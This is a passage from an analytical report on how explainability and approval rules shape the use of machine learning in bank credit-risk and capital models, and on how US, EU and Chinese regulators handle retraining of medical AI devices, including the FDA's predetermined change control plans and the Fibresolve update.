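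IIF and EY (2022) later asked 43 institutions worldwide more broadly about machine learning in credit-risk analysis. They found that 52% of respondents used it in production for some kind of credit-risk analysis and another 25% were running experiments, though some institutions skipped questions. All four US firms had such models in production, which suggests that the duty to give reasons does not stop large US lenders from using machine learning, although some of these models may not be used to refuse loans. Respondents named explainability, IT infrastructure, supervisory considerations and data quality as the main obstacles.

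The EBA asked about capital models in a consultation that opened in November 2021 and led to its 2023 report. It received 14 responses, eight of them from associations, and cautioned that many answers described expectations more than experience. Most banks still used some form of regression for capital. Where they used or planned to use machine learning, it was mainly to rank borrowers by risk. One respondent suggested a reason unrelated to explainability: a bank can rank borrowers using a few years of data, but it needs long-run averages to set the default rate for each grade, and newer data sources don't go back far enough.

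To address the explanation problem, respondents most often named Shapley values (40%), followed by fuller documentation and reporting (28%) and charts (20%). These percentages are probably shares of all mentions rather than shares of banks, because 40% of 14 is not a whole number and the figures fit a total of 25 mentions better.

The French Banking Federation (FBF), one of the associations that replied, said in its *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* that its members did not use sophisticated machine learning in their IRB models. They found such models hard to interpret and implement, and were unsure whether the regulator would accept them. This is the most direct evidence that the rules affected model choice, because the banks themselves cited uncertainty about the regulator as a reason. But they were answering that regulator's questions and had an interest in clearer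 or easier rules. The EBA's 14 replies already include this one, so it isn't a second, independent finding.

In the same reply, the FBF reported that some members had considerable experience with machine learning models for deciding whether to grant loans. These banks were more willing to use a complex model for lending than for capital, even though the borrowers and much of the data are much the same. Loan officers also need to understand a score, so the difference probably has less to do with explainability than with the burden of getting a capital model approved and uncertainty about the outcome.

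Banks may also have had less to gain from machine learning. The FBF expected the coming EU capital rules, which include the output floor, to limit its advantage over simpler models. A bank has little reason to argue with its supervisor over a better model if the model wouldn't save it much capital.

The ECB's 2025 section could discourage banks from using boosted trees by adding work, or encourage them by reducing the uncertainty that the French banks complained about. There appears to be no public count of the machine learning capital models that the ECB has approved since then. In the UK, none of the banks in Grant Thornton's 2026 survey had permission to use one.

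### Credit scoring and fraud detection in the same banks

Banks also use machine learning to detect fraud, where they don't have to give reasons for refusing a loan or get capital permission. Between May and August 2025, the ECB and national supervisors held workshops on AI in credit scoring and fraud detection with 13 banks from nine European countries. The supervisors chose them from banks that already reported using AI for at least one of the two tasks. Ten of the banks used it for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection, so at least seven used it for both.

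*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes the main findings, and the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) gives more detail.

| | Credit scoring | Fraud detection |
|---|---|---|
| Main techniques | Tree-based models | Tree-based models and neural networks |
| Generative AI | None | None |
| Learning after deployment | None | None |
| Role of staff | Staff decide with the model's help, except on some small retail loans | Investigators follow up alerts that the model raises in real time |
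| Introduction | Often alongside older tools, at least at first | Often in one channel, process step or region first |
| Developer | Mostly the bank itself | Mostly the bank itself, sometimes a vendor |
| Expected status under the AI Act | High-risk | Usually not high-risk |

The use of tree-based models for credit scoring is the clearest evidence against a strong version of the claim that explainability rules lead lenders to choose simpler models. The banks using them were preparing for the AI Act's high-risk duties and had supervisors who ask about explainability, yet they chose models that are much harder to explain than a scorecard. Several also kept their older tools running, partly for more assurance about explainability. Most reported that they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, but they disagreed on what "explainable" means, and a few did not seem to fully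 understand how some models reached their results.

Neural networks are nearly absent from credit scoring, which fits the idea that explanation duties limit model choice. But credit scoring and fraud detection differ in other ways that might lead a bank to use boosted trees for loans and neural networks for fraud even without those duties. A fraud system processes millions of card payments in sequence, which suits neural networks, while a loan application is a short table of facts, on which boosted trees tend to do well. Banks often learn within weeks whether a payment was fraudulent but may wait a year or more to see whether a borrower defaults, so they have far more recent examples of fraud to train on. Wrongly refusing a loan can also do more harm than a false fraud alert, since the applicant may lose a home while the cardholder may only have to deal with a phone call. Fraudsters also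 adapt quickly, which makes a flexible model more valuable for detecting fraud.

None of the banks let a model keep learning after deployment. Singh and colleagues link this to the wish to keep models stable and auditable. The banks also froze their fraud detection models, so rules specific to credit can't be the only cause. Ordinary model risk management covers both credit and fraud models and could explain it. Or the banks may have worried that if a fraud model learned from every transaction, criminals could teach it to treat their payments as normal.

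The workshops are weak evidence of how common these choices are. The banks reported on themselves, and the sample excluded banks that had avoided AI. The ECB published totals instead of each bank's answers, so the comparison is only partly within the same banks. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising to the whole sector.

According to the ECB, the ten credit-scoring banks made up about 67% of the large banks that reported having AI credit scoring in production, and the ten fraud-detection banks made up about 26% of those that reported having AI fraud detection. That implies that about 15 of the roughly 110 large banks the ECB surveyed for 2024 used AI for credit scoring and about 38 used it for fraud detection. AI fraud detection was therefore more than twice as common. The rules might explain the gap, but so might the other differences between the tasks. The counts also depend on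 whether each bank regards logistic regression as AI, which the AI Act had not clearly settled.

### Complex models in supporting roles

A bank can use boosted trees during development and a simpler model, such as a scorecard, to make the decisions.

Variable selection is one such use. A developer with 500 possible inputs trains a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and sees which inputs affect its predictions most. The developer drops those with no sensible economic meaning and fits a logistic regression to perhaps a dozen of the rest. The French banks named this as one of their main uses of machine learning, and the EBA reports the same use of random forests and boosted trees elsewhere. The final model is easy to read, but a reviewer can still ask why the developer chose those inputs, so the developer also needs a record of the selection.

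A bank can also use a complex model as a challenger to its approved one. It trains boosted trees on the same loans and compares the two models. If the trees rank borrowers much better, the developers look for what the approved model doesn't capture, such as the combination of high debt and irregular income, and may add it as a new input. In the EBA's view, the capital rules on model changes allow a bank to retrain a challenger automatically on new data as often as it likes, provided the approved rating system stays the same. Under these rules, a bank can end up maintaining and validating two models, a simple official one that changes every few years and a complex one that changes often.

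The third design is distillation, in which the complex model teaches a simpler one. The developer first trains boosted trees on past loans, then uses them to give each applicant i an estimated probability of default, qᵢ. The simpler model learns to reproduce those estimates instead of the original record of who defaulted. With logistic regression as the student, the developer can choose the coefficients b that minimise

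Σᵢ [log(qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ)) − (b₀ + b₁xᵢ₁ + … + bₙxᵢₙ)]²

A past loan shows only whether the borrower defaulted, and a careful borrower may default through bad luck. The teacher model's estimate of default risk, say 4%, smooths out some of that luck, so the student model may learn more from each example. The developer can also use the teacher to score refused applicants, for whom the bank has no repayment record. Its scores for them are guesses, however, and the student will reproduce any errors.

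In the earlier example, the teacher took off 0 points for high debt alone, 10 for irregular income alone and 40 for both. A purely additive student can't reproduce this interaction. If equal numbers of applicants have neither problem, only high debt, only irregular income, and both, the best additive student adds 7.5 points to everyone's starting score, then takes off 15 for high debt and 25 for irregular income. An applicant with both problems therefore loses a net 32.5 points instead of 40, and the teacher's estimate of that applicant's odds of default is about 1.3 times the student's. Adding an input for having both problems would remove the error, and the lender could still explain that input in a sentence.

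Distillation also makes refusal notices straightforward, because the lender uses the student model to make the decision and can take the reasons from its points. If the lender instead uses the trees to decide and the student only to write the notices, an applicant might be told that time in their current job counted against them when the loan was refused because of their debt. Regulation B requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored, so such a notice would be wrong even if the two models usually agree closely.

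The French banks listed variable selection and challenger models among their uses of machine learning but did not mention distillation, so distillation may be less common. All three designs make survey answers harder to interpret. For example, a bank whose random forest chose every input to its logistic regression could truthfully report that its capital calculation uses no machine learning model.

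## What simpler models cost and whether they are easier to audit

A bank that keeps logistic regression to avoid trouble with its supervisor may rank borrowers less accurately than it would with a more complex model. Estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to several points of AUC. There is less evidence on whether simpler models are easier to audit, and a logistic regression with hundreds of inputs isn't easy to read either.

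### How much accuracy a lender gives up

*Measuring the model risk-adjusted performance of machine learning algorithms* (Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez, 2022), by two economists at Spain's central bank, reviews studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression for predicting default. It reports gains of up to 20% from machine learning, mostly in AUC. The gains did not rise steadily with complexity, and deep neural networks did not always beat tree models. The 20% figure is the best result from studies with very different loans and methods, so it is a poor guide to what a typical bank would gain. In an older benchmark of 41 methods, cited in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), combinations of models gained 3 to 5 points of AUC.

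The two economists also ran their own test on "Give Me Some Credit", a public set of 120,000 loans with 11 facts about each borrower. They added the square of each value so that logistic regression could fit simple curves. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.800, a neural network 0.817, and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, 0.853. The 95% interval for XGBoost ran from 0.848 to 0.858, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But a careful scorecard might have narrowed the gap, because its bands can follow a sudden jump in risk that a squared term misses.

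*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, May 2026) made a much broader comparison, testing 33 methods on 14 sets of loans. Logistic regression averaged 0.715, XGBoost 0.725 and CatBoost, another boosting program, 0.750. Switching from XGBoost to CatBoost therefore raised the average more than switching from logistic regression to XGBoost.

TabPFN-3 scored highest, at 0.764. It is a neural network that its makers trained in advance on artificial tables of data. A lender gives it a table of past loans with their outcomes, and it estimates the risk of new applicants without further training. It beat logistic regression on all 14 data sets. Given pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, it rated the defaulter as riskier in about 50 more of every 1,000 pairs than logistic regression did, on average.

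At the other extreme, logistic regression predicted almost as well as boosted trees in *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021), which used data on about 300,000 US credit cards opened in 2012, with 518 inputs for each borrower. Many of these inputs already summarise a credit history, such as the percentage of accounts ever paid late. These summaries probably gave logistic regression most of the patterns that boosted trees would otherwise have had to find.

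| Data | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give Me Some Credit" | 0.800 | 0.853 (XGBoost) | 0.817 |
| Average of 14 data sets | 0.715 | 0.725 (XGBoost), 0.750 (CatBoost) | 0.764 (TabPFN-3) |
| US credit cards, 2012 | 0.863 | 0.867 (XGBoost) | 0.850 to 0.864 |

The loss also depends on how many borrowers default. Baesens and colleagues took six large data sets and removed defaults step by step. With a default rate of 15%, CatBoost scored 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716. At 0.25%, CatBoost was slightly behind, at 0.683 to 0.689, because boosted trees had too few defaults to learn from. A bank with very few defaults might therefore lose nothing by choosing logistic regression over boosted trees, though TabPFN-3 still led both at 0.718. The German corporate loans described earlier had default rates of 2% to 3%, where CatBoost would probably keep some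 of its lead.

A model used to set capital has to estimate how many borrowers will default, as well as rank them by risk. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on every data set, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08. CatBoost predicted too many, by 1.27 points. A bank can correct these estimates afterwards, but validators then have to check the correction too. With TabPFN-3, they would also have to examine a network that an outside company trained and may later change.

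All three tests used loans held out at random, so they don't show which kind of model would hold up best in a recession.

### A score for supervisory risk

The Banco de España economists tried to weigh the gain in accuracy against the difficulty of getting a model approved. In the working paper behind their 2022 article, *Machine learning in credit risk*, they listed 13 factors that might worry a supervisor, including stability, overfitting, interpretability, bias and dependence on outside suppliers. The risk of model i in use j is a weighted sum over these factors:

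Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ wₘⱼ Xᵢₘ

X is the model's rank on factor m, from 1 for the least risky of six models to 6 for the riskiest, and w is the factor's weight for a given use. In a summary of this work, Alonso and Carbo gave XGBoost a risk score of 1.85 for calculating capital and 2.80 for pricing loans, where interpretability and bias matter more. They describe the ranks as "strictly based on expert judgement", so other experts could order the same models differently. Each supervisor would also choose its own weights.

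Their 2022 article relies somewhat less on judgement. It groups the 13 factors into three categories and scores each model from 1 to 5 in each category, based on measurements of five factors. Each category's weight comes from counting how often regulatory documents use words related to it. The weighted sums for capital models are as follows, where lasso is a form of logistic regression that drops inputs of little value.

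| Category | Weight for capital | Lasso | Single decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 7.90 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Technology | 2.50 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Market conduct, including interpretability | 3.75 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | | 14.15 | 29.95 | 28.30 |

XGBoost has twice the risk of Lasso and an AUC about 5 points higher. Anyone can read a single decision tree from top to bottom, yet it is slightly riskier than XGBoost because its results changed more when the economists retrained it on different samples. For deciding who gets a loan, where market conduct has more weight, XGBoost is the riskier of the two.

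The measurements are crude. For models that are not inherently interpretable, the score for market conduct depends on how long a computer takes to run SHAP, a common explanation method. SHAP took 8 seconds for XGBoost and 2,000 seconds for a neural network. A faster computer would cut both times without making either explanation more accurate. Word counts are also a doubtful basis for the weights, since a subject that regulators mention often may rarely lead them to reject a model.

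Turning the measurements into scores also still requires judgement. The neural network scores 5 for statistics in one of the article's tables but 4 in the table used to calculate its total of 55.35. With a 5, the total would be 63.25. The score is probably more useful for organising a discussion with a supervisor than for estimating the cost of an audit.

### When a regulator can see only part of a model

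Blattner and colleagues ask whether a regulator should ban complex models or allow them and inspect a short summary. In their theory, a lender wants the most accurate predictions and a regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between racial groups or more caution about a recession. The regulator can't take in a model with hundreds of inputs, so the summary consists of the coefficients from a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few inputs.

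Under a ban, the lender may use only a linear formula with those few inputs, and the regulator can dictate every number in it. Without one, the lender may build any model, but the regulator dictates the coefficients in the summary, and the lender then makes the rest of the model as accurate as it can.

Suppose the regulator can inspect only one input. In this invented example, half of all applicants have defaulted before and half, independently, have a credit line secured on their home. The lender and the regulator agree on how much a past default matters. If an applicant has a credit line, the lender adds 4 percentage points to the chance of repayment, based on average conditions. The regulator, thinking of a recession, would subtract 6. The typical error is measured against the regulator's preferred predictions.

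| Rule | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Simple model that uses only past default | 3 points |
| Complex model, regulator inspects past default | 5 points |
| Complex model, regulator inspects the credit line | 0 points |

The simple model leaves out the credit line, so its predictions are 3 points too high for applicants who have one and 3 points too low for those who don't. In a complex model, inspecting past default doesn't help because the lender and the regulator already agree about it. They still differ by 10 points on the credit line, and inspecting that removes the whole disagreement.

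In general, the regulator does better by allowing complex models when

min E[(f − f* − x′β)²] < min E[(f* − x′β)²]

Here f is the lender's ideal prediction, f* is the regulator's, x contains the few inputs the regulator can inspect, and each side uses the best possible coefficients β. The left side is the disagreement that remains after the regulator has set the coefficients. The right side is the accuracy the regulator loses by requiring a simple model. A ban makes sense only if the disagreement is large or too complicated to capture in a short summary.

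The regulator should therefore inspect the inputs that best predict the disagreement. Most explanation tools select the inputs that best summarise the model's average behaviour, and there may be no disagreement about those inputs. If the two sides differ only in which group of borrowers they care about most, a fully flexible model suits both, because it can make the best prediction for each borrower.

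To apply this result, the regulator has to know the lender's data and which predictions the regulator itself prefers well enough to set the right coefficients. Blattner and colleagues calculated these coefficients in their test on the credit-card data by training XGBoost on the regulator's goals. Few supervisors could do that for every lender. The theory also assumes that the summary accurately describes the model in use.

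In the first test, the regulator wanted similar average scores for minority and other applicants. The simple model and the summary each had five inputs, and the lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

| Model | Gap in approval rates, percentage points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no limits | 4.6 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, lender's preferred version | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
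| Simple, regulator's preferred version | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

With the targeted summary, the complex model was more accurate and more equal across the groups than either simple model. The general summary relied on signs of past trouble with debt. The targeted one included more inputs about access to credit, such as the average card limit, and these differed more between the groups.

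The second test involved a regulator worried about a recession. It made the extreme assumption that 50,000 rejected applicants would all repay in good times and all default in bad times. Targeting made little difference. The error in bad times was 0.1555 with the targeted summary and 0.1564 with the general one, compared with 0.1752 for the regulator's simple model. The lender was also better off than under that simple model, but it would have done better still if free to choose its own. By the lender's measure, which puts a 20% weight on bad times, the error would then have been about 0.123, compared with 0.131 under the targeted summary.

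These tests probably exaggerate how much accuracy simple models lose. A linear regression with all 518 inputs had an error of 0.0959, which recovers about 85% of the accuracy the lender's five-input model lost. Most of the loss therefore came from using so few inputs rather than from the linear form, although a regression with 518 inputs would not count as transparent either. Blattner and colleagues got similar results when they allowed more inputs, but they did not test a well-built scorecard.

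### How SHAP works and where it fails

A reviewer who accepts a complex model usually depends on a post-hoc explanation, which SR 26-2 and the ECB both allow for. SHAP estimates Shapley values, the averages used earlier to divide a lost 40 points between debt and income. With two inputs, the contribution of input 1 is

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(2)]

where v(∅) is the average prediction for all applicants, v(1) is the average prediction when only input 1 is known, and v(1,2) is the prediction for the applicant in question. The contributions always add up to the difference between that applicant's prediction and the average.

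Suppose a model predicts a 12% chance of default for applicants with a high card balance, meaning one near their limit, and 2% for everyone else, ignoring missed payments. Half of all applicants have a high balance, half have missed a payment, and 90% of those who missed a payment also have a high balance. To explain the 12% for an applicant with both problems, the software has to fill in whichever input it treats as unknown. It can draw the value from all applicants or only from those who match this one on the known input.

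| | Drawn from all applicants | Drawn from similar applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, nothing known | 7% | 7% |
| Only the high balance known | 12% | 12% |
| Only the missed payment known | 7% | 11% |
| Both known | 12% | 12% |
| Contribution of the high balance | 5 points | 3 points |
| Contribution of the missed payment | 0 points | 2 points |

Drawing from similar applicants assigns 2 points to the missed payment even though the model does not use it. A US refusal notice that listed missed payments as a reason would therefore be wrong. Drawing from all applicants avoids this mistake, but with other models it can produce the unrealistic borrowers mentioned earlier. Neither option is right for every purpose, so two competent analysts can explain the same decision differently.

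Correlated inputs also make explanations unstable. A second model that used missed payments and ignored card balances would give 90% of applicants the same prediction as the first, but the explanation for our applicant would change completely. Retraining on slightly different loans can make a model switch from one input to the other. Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez cite research that found correlations could seriously distort SHAP, but also a study that concluded SHAP was about as informative as the coefficients of a logistic regression.

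*Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models?* (Alonso and Carbo, 2022) tests explanations against known right answers, using artificial data designed to resemble credit records. SHAP identified the relevant inputs better than permutation importance, which shuffles one input among borrowers and measures how much accuracy the model loses. But the quality of the explanations varied considerably with the data and the type of model, so a bank can't assume that a method will still work after either changes.

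SHAP and permutation importance are likely to disagree somewhat, because SHAP measures how much an input changes the predictions and permutation importance measures how much it improves them. If a model relies heavily on an input that is mostly noise, SHAP will rank that input high and permutation importance will rank it low. A reviewer who runs both may learn more from where the rankings differ than from either ranking alone.

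A lender could also deliberately fool the tools used to explain its model. Blattner and colleagues cite research on such attacks against SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to predictions near a single applicant. Both tools test a model on artificial applicants, so a dishonest developer could build a model that detects these applicants and treats them differently from real ones.

### Models designed to be readable

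Critics of post-hoc explanation, such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argue that it can mislead and that lenders should use interpretable models for important decisions. If an interpretable model predicts as well as an opaque one, a separate explanation only adds something that could be wrong. Blattner and colleagues object that requiring interpretability can force a lender to give up useful flexibility. Much of this dispute depends on whether some interpretable models are nearly as accurate as opaque ones, and a five-input linear regression isn't a fair test of that.

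Monotonic constraints make boosted trees partly auditable. The developer tells the boosting program, for example, that more missed payments may never lower the estimated risk. The program then rejects any split that breaks this rule and limits later splits so they can't undo it. A reviewer can rely on the direction of each constrained effect without an explanation tool. The constraint probably reduces accuracy only slightly when the rule is true, and it may help where data are scarce by blocking accidental patterns. But it doesn't restrict how inputs combine, so the reviewer still can't see directly how much each one matters.

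Boosted trees restricted to one or two inputs each, as described earlier, form an additive model, which is easier to read because it gives each input its own curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢ can curve or jump, whereas logistic regression fits a straight line, and each fᵢⱼ describes the joint effect of a pair of inputs that the developer has chosen to include. Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine is a leading example of this kind of model. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) explains that the training program cycles through the inputs many times, one at a time, in steps so small that the order of the inputs hardly matters.

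A reviewer can look at each curve and see exactly what it contributes to any applicant's score. But 30 inputs form 435 possible pairs, so the model stays readable only if the developer keeps few of them. Correlated inputs are still a problem. Retraining could shift part of the effect from the curve for card balances to the curve for missed payments, so the explanation would change even though it would be exact for each version of the model.

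Additive models seem to lose little accuracy. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites a 2023 credit-scoring test in which the explainable boosting machine performed about as well as XGBoost, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) makes the same claim more generally. But matching XGBoost may be a modest standard. Baesens and colleagues found XGBoost only 0.01 ahead of logistic regression on average, and they did not test the explainable boosting machine against CatBoost or TabPFN-3.

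*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) describes a boosting method that produces a points table a person can add up by hand. On 12 data sets, each split at random 50 times, it came close to XGBoost on many tasks, even though only XGBoost had its settings tuned extensively. The tests were not specific to credit. Another option is to extract rules from small trees and add them to a logistic regression as extra inputs, as *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* describes.

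None of these studies measured how long reviewers took or how many faults they found in each kind of model. The claim that interpretable models are easier to audit therefore rests mainly on the models' structure, which can mislead even in a linear regression. Blattner and colleagues report a regression of credit-card default on eight inputs, including a flag for a missing balance on the borrower's newest premium card and another for a missing credit limit on the same card. Each flag alone has a correlation of 0.26 with default, but in the regression the first has a coefficient of +9.50 and the second −9.49.

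The flags for a missing balance and a missing limit seem to be near duplicates, so their effects cancel out for almost every borrower. But an examiner who read the table one row at a time would conclude that a missing balance makes default far more likely and a missing limit makes it far less likely. Similarly, in the five-input summary of the lender's unrestricted model, having more accounts at least 60 days late goes with a lower predicted risk, apparently because the percentage of accounts ever late already captures most of the same information.

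Logistic regression coefficients are also hard to interpret because they describe odds rather than probabilities. A coefficient of 0.7 raises a 1% chance of default to about 2%, but a 30% chance to about 46%. Reviewers can learn to allow for that. Duplicate inputs are harder to deal with because someone has to notice them first, although dropping one of the two card flags would barely reduce accuracy.

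## Why medical AI models are frozen after approval, and how pre-approved changes work

Device regulators depend heavily on tests of one particular version of an imaging network, because nobody can read its weights the way a loan officer reads a scorecard. Once the maker retrains the network, those test results come from a version that hospitals no longer use. Regulators in the US, the EU and China therefore require a new review of important changes, and makers mostly sell locked models. Since 2023, the FDA has also approved some changes in advance.

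### Changes that need a new review

The US system evaluates a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). For devices cleared through the 510(k) route, the FDA requires a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. For software, this includes changes that significantly alter clinical functions or performance specifications, as Healthcare Dive reported when the agency clarified the rule. The manufacturer makes the initial decision about whether a change needs a new application and records its reasons.

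The maker of the software that marks suspected bleeding on head scans can probably correct a spelling mistake on the screen without asking anyone. If it retrains the network on 50,000 more scans to find smaller bleeds, it probably needs a new application, even if tests show an improvement. Whether it needs one depends on whether the change could significantly affect safety, and a network that finds more small bleeds overall might still do worse on elderly patients.

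FDA reviews take long enough to affect release schedules. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, covers the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026 and reports a median wait of 170.5 days for an ordinary 510(k) decision. A maker that retrained its model every three months would have a second update ready before the FDA had ruled on the first. The maker would do better to combine a year's changes in one application. Some changes to a maker's own device qualify for a shorter review, the Special 510(k), which took a median of 29 days.

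In the EU, a significant change to a medical AI model can require a new conformity assessment under device law. Once the AI Act's duties for medical devices begin, the same update can also require one under that law if it is a substantial modification. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that it remains unclear what counts as a substantial modification. A manufacturer that can't tell whether an update qualifies has a reason not to make it.

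Some makers can't fully lock their products. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) discusses medical systems built on another company's general-purpose model. If that company retrains its model, the medical system can start to behave differently even though neither its maker nor the hospital has changed anything. To keep the product fixed, the maker would need its supplier to keep offering the old version.

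China also requires locked models, but it treats changes to the algorithm and changes to the data differently. A change to the algorithm normally counts as major and needs a new submission, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026), a paper with an author at a research institute of the device maker United Imaging. If the maker only adds training data, the change is major when performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version. The maker can handle minor changes under its own quality procedures.

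The Chinese rule for new data classifies an update by whether the change in performance is statistically significant, so the classification can depend on the size of the test set. Suppose retraining raises the share of bleeds found from 90% to 92%. In a test on 200 patients with bleeds, the new version might find 8 that the old one missed and miss 4 that the old one found, a difference that could easily happen by chance (p ≈ 0.39). With the same pattern in 4,000 patients, the counts would be 160 and 80, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The same update would be minor after the small test and major after the large one, so a maker hoping to avoid a new submission has a reason to test on fewer patients.

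### The contents of a change plan

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists future changes that a maker may release without a new application. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. The FDA's current advice on writing a plan is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Plans are optional, and the agency reviews each one together with the device.

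FDA staff described the three parts of a plan in a webinar on an earlier version of the agency's *Final Guidance* (2025). The first is a description of modifications, which lists each change and states whether it will be automatic or manual, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The second is a modification protocol. For each change, it sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and release the update, including the results the new version must achieve. The FDA recommends a table linking each change to these four steps. Part of the table for the head-scan software might look like this (the figures are invented).

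| Planned change | Data | Retraining | Required result | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on scans from more hospitals | New scans labelled by three radiologists, with no patient in both training and test sets | Same network design, new weights | Sensitivity and specificity at most 2 points below the authorised version | All hospitals, with new performance figures in the instructions |
| Accept scans from a new scanner model | At least 400 test scans from that scanner | None | Sensitivity of at least 90% on that scanner | Hospitals that own the scanner |

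Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag.

The third part is an impact assessment. The maker compares the device with each change against the unchanged device, explains how the protocol limits the risks, and considers what happens when the changes combine. In the example, the maker would have to ask whether a network retrained on scans from more hospitals still works on the new scanner.

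When an update is ready, the maker checks whether the plan lists it, whether the team followed the protocol, and whether the results met the plan's requirements. If so, the maker documents the change and releases it. If the retrained network falls 3 points short on sensitivity, the plan does not cover the update and the ordinary rules apply, which usually means a new application.

In one FDA example, software highlights possible cancers during imaging with a special drug. The software's pre-approved plan allows the maker to speed up detection if sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The maker can therefore release a retrained version that runs 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy without seeking new approval. It would need new approval for a version used with a different dose of the drug, because the plan does not mention the dose and the change could significantly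 affect safety.

The FDA will generally consider plans to improve performance through retraining, accept new sources of the same type of input, add limited new types of input, or adapt the device for a subgroup of the patients already covered. A change must keep the device within its intended use, and the agency recommends limiting a plan to a few specific changes that the maker can test. It does not rule out automatic updates but suggests firm limits on them. An open-ended plan to let the model learn from whatever data arrive would probably not qualify.

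A plan is also tied to the version of the device the FDA authorised it with. If the manufacturer later makes a significant change outside the plan, it must submit the changed device and get the plan authorised again. A company that uses a device with a plan as the comparator in a 510(k) application must compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. This prevents unreviewed updates from becoming the standard for the next product.

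### Fibresolve

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it, and some patients need a surgical biopsy to settle the diagnosis. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 through the De Novo route, for new types of device with low or moderate risk. That authorisation included a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe the first update under the plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. Several of them work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

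Version 1 is a neural network that uses only the scan. For version 2, the company kept this network and added a second branch, a vision transformer, which divides the scan into patches and learns how they relate. The new branch also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. The software combines the outputs of the two branches. If any of these three patient details is missing, it uses version 1 instead.

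The update introduced a new design and new types of input, but the company trained the new branch on the same group of patients as version 1. Under the Chinese rule, the new design alone would normally have made the update a major change.

To test the update, the company ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study behind the original authorisation, none of whom had been in the training data. In 94.7% of cases, doctors had lung tissue from surgery to support the diagnosis. The percentages in the paper correspond to the following counts.

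| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPF patients correctly identified, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other patients correctly identified, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The researchers tested both versions on the same patients, so differences between patients can't explain the gap. To get the intervals, they drew a new sample of patients from the cohort 3,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the differences each time.

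The plan required only that version 2 be non-inferior to version 1, with a margin of −10 percentage points, so the data had to rule out a loss of 10 points or more in either measure. Version 2 passed easily. But by a rough calculation, a version that found 30 of the 83 IPF patients, four fewer than version 1, could also have passed if the two versions rarely disagreed otherwise. The company had based the margin on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, which was 31.0%, or 10 points below the estimate. By that method, a smaller original study would have allowed a wider margin.

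If each update only had to perform nearly as well as the one before, small losses could add up over several updates. Comparing each update with the originally authorised version prevents this.

The gain is uncertain. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call it modest and report a p-value of 1.00 from McNemar's test, which compares paired results. The published percentages imply that the versions disagreed on ten patients, with five switching to positive and five to negative. The p-value seems to reflect this even split, so it doesn't show that the versions are equally accurate. Version 2 was correct for eight of the ten, which gives a p-value of about 0.11 for a difference in accuracy. On the thin-slice scans the company intends the product for, version 2 found one more IPF patient out of 40. Both versions found only 11.8% of IPF patients whose lungs still worked well.

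The two versions could differ on only 271 of the 300 patients. The other 29 had no forced vital capacity measurement, so the fallback gave them the same result in both versions by design. Among the 271, version 2 identified 32 of 75 IPF patients and version 1 identified 29. The researchers credit the extra clinical facts with some of the improvement, but version 2 also added a new network. They did not test the two additions separately because, they say, that would have required models outside the two versions in the plan.

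Reusing the same 300 patients was much faster than running a new study, and the company already had reliable diagnoses for them. The first reuse probably does little damage if, as the paper reports, the company made a single change that it had specified in advance. The risk of a misleading result grows if a company tries many versions on one cohort and keeps the best. Suppose it tested ten versions that were all as good as version 1 and whose errors were independent. With the uncertainty seen here, the best of the ten would appear to gain about 4 points of sensitivity by luck, slightly more than Fibresolve's measured gain. A reviewer would need a record of every version tested on the cohort to rule this out.

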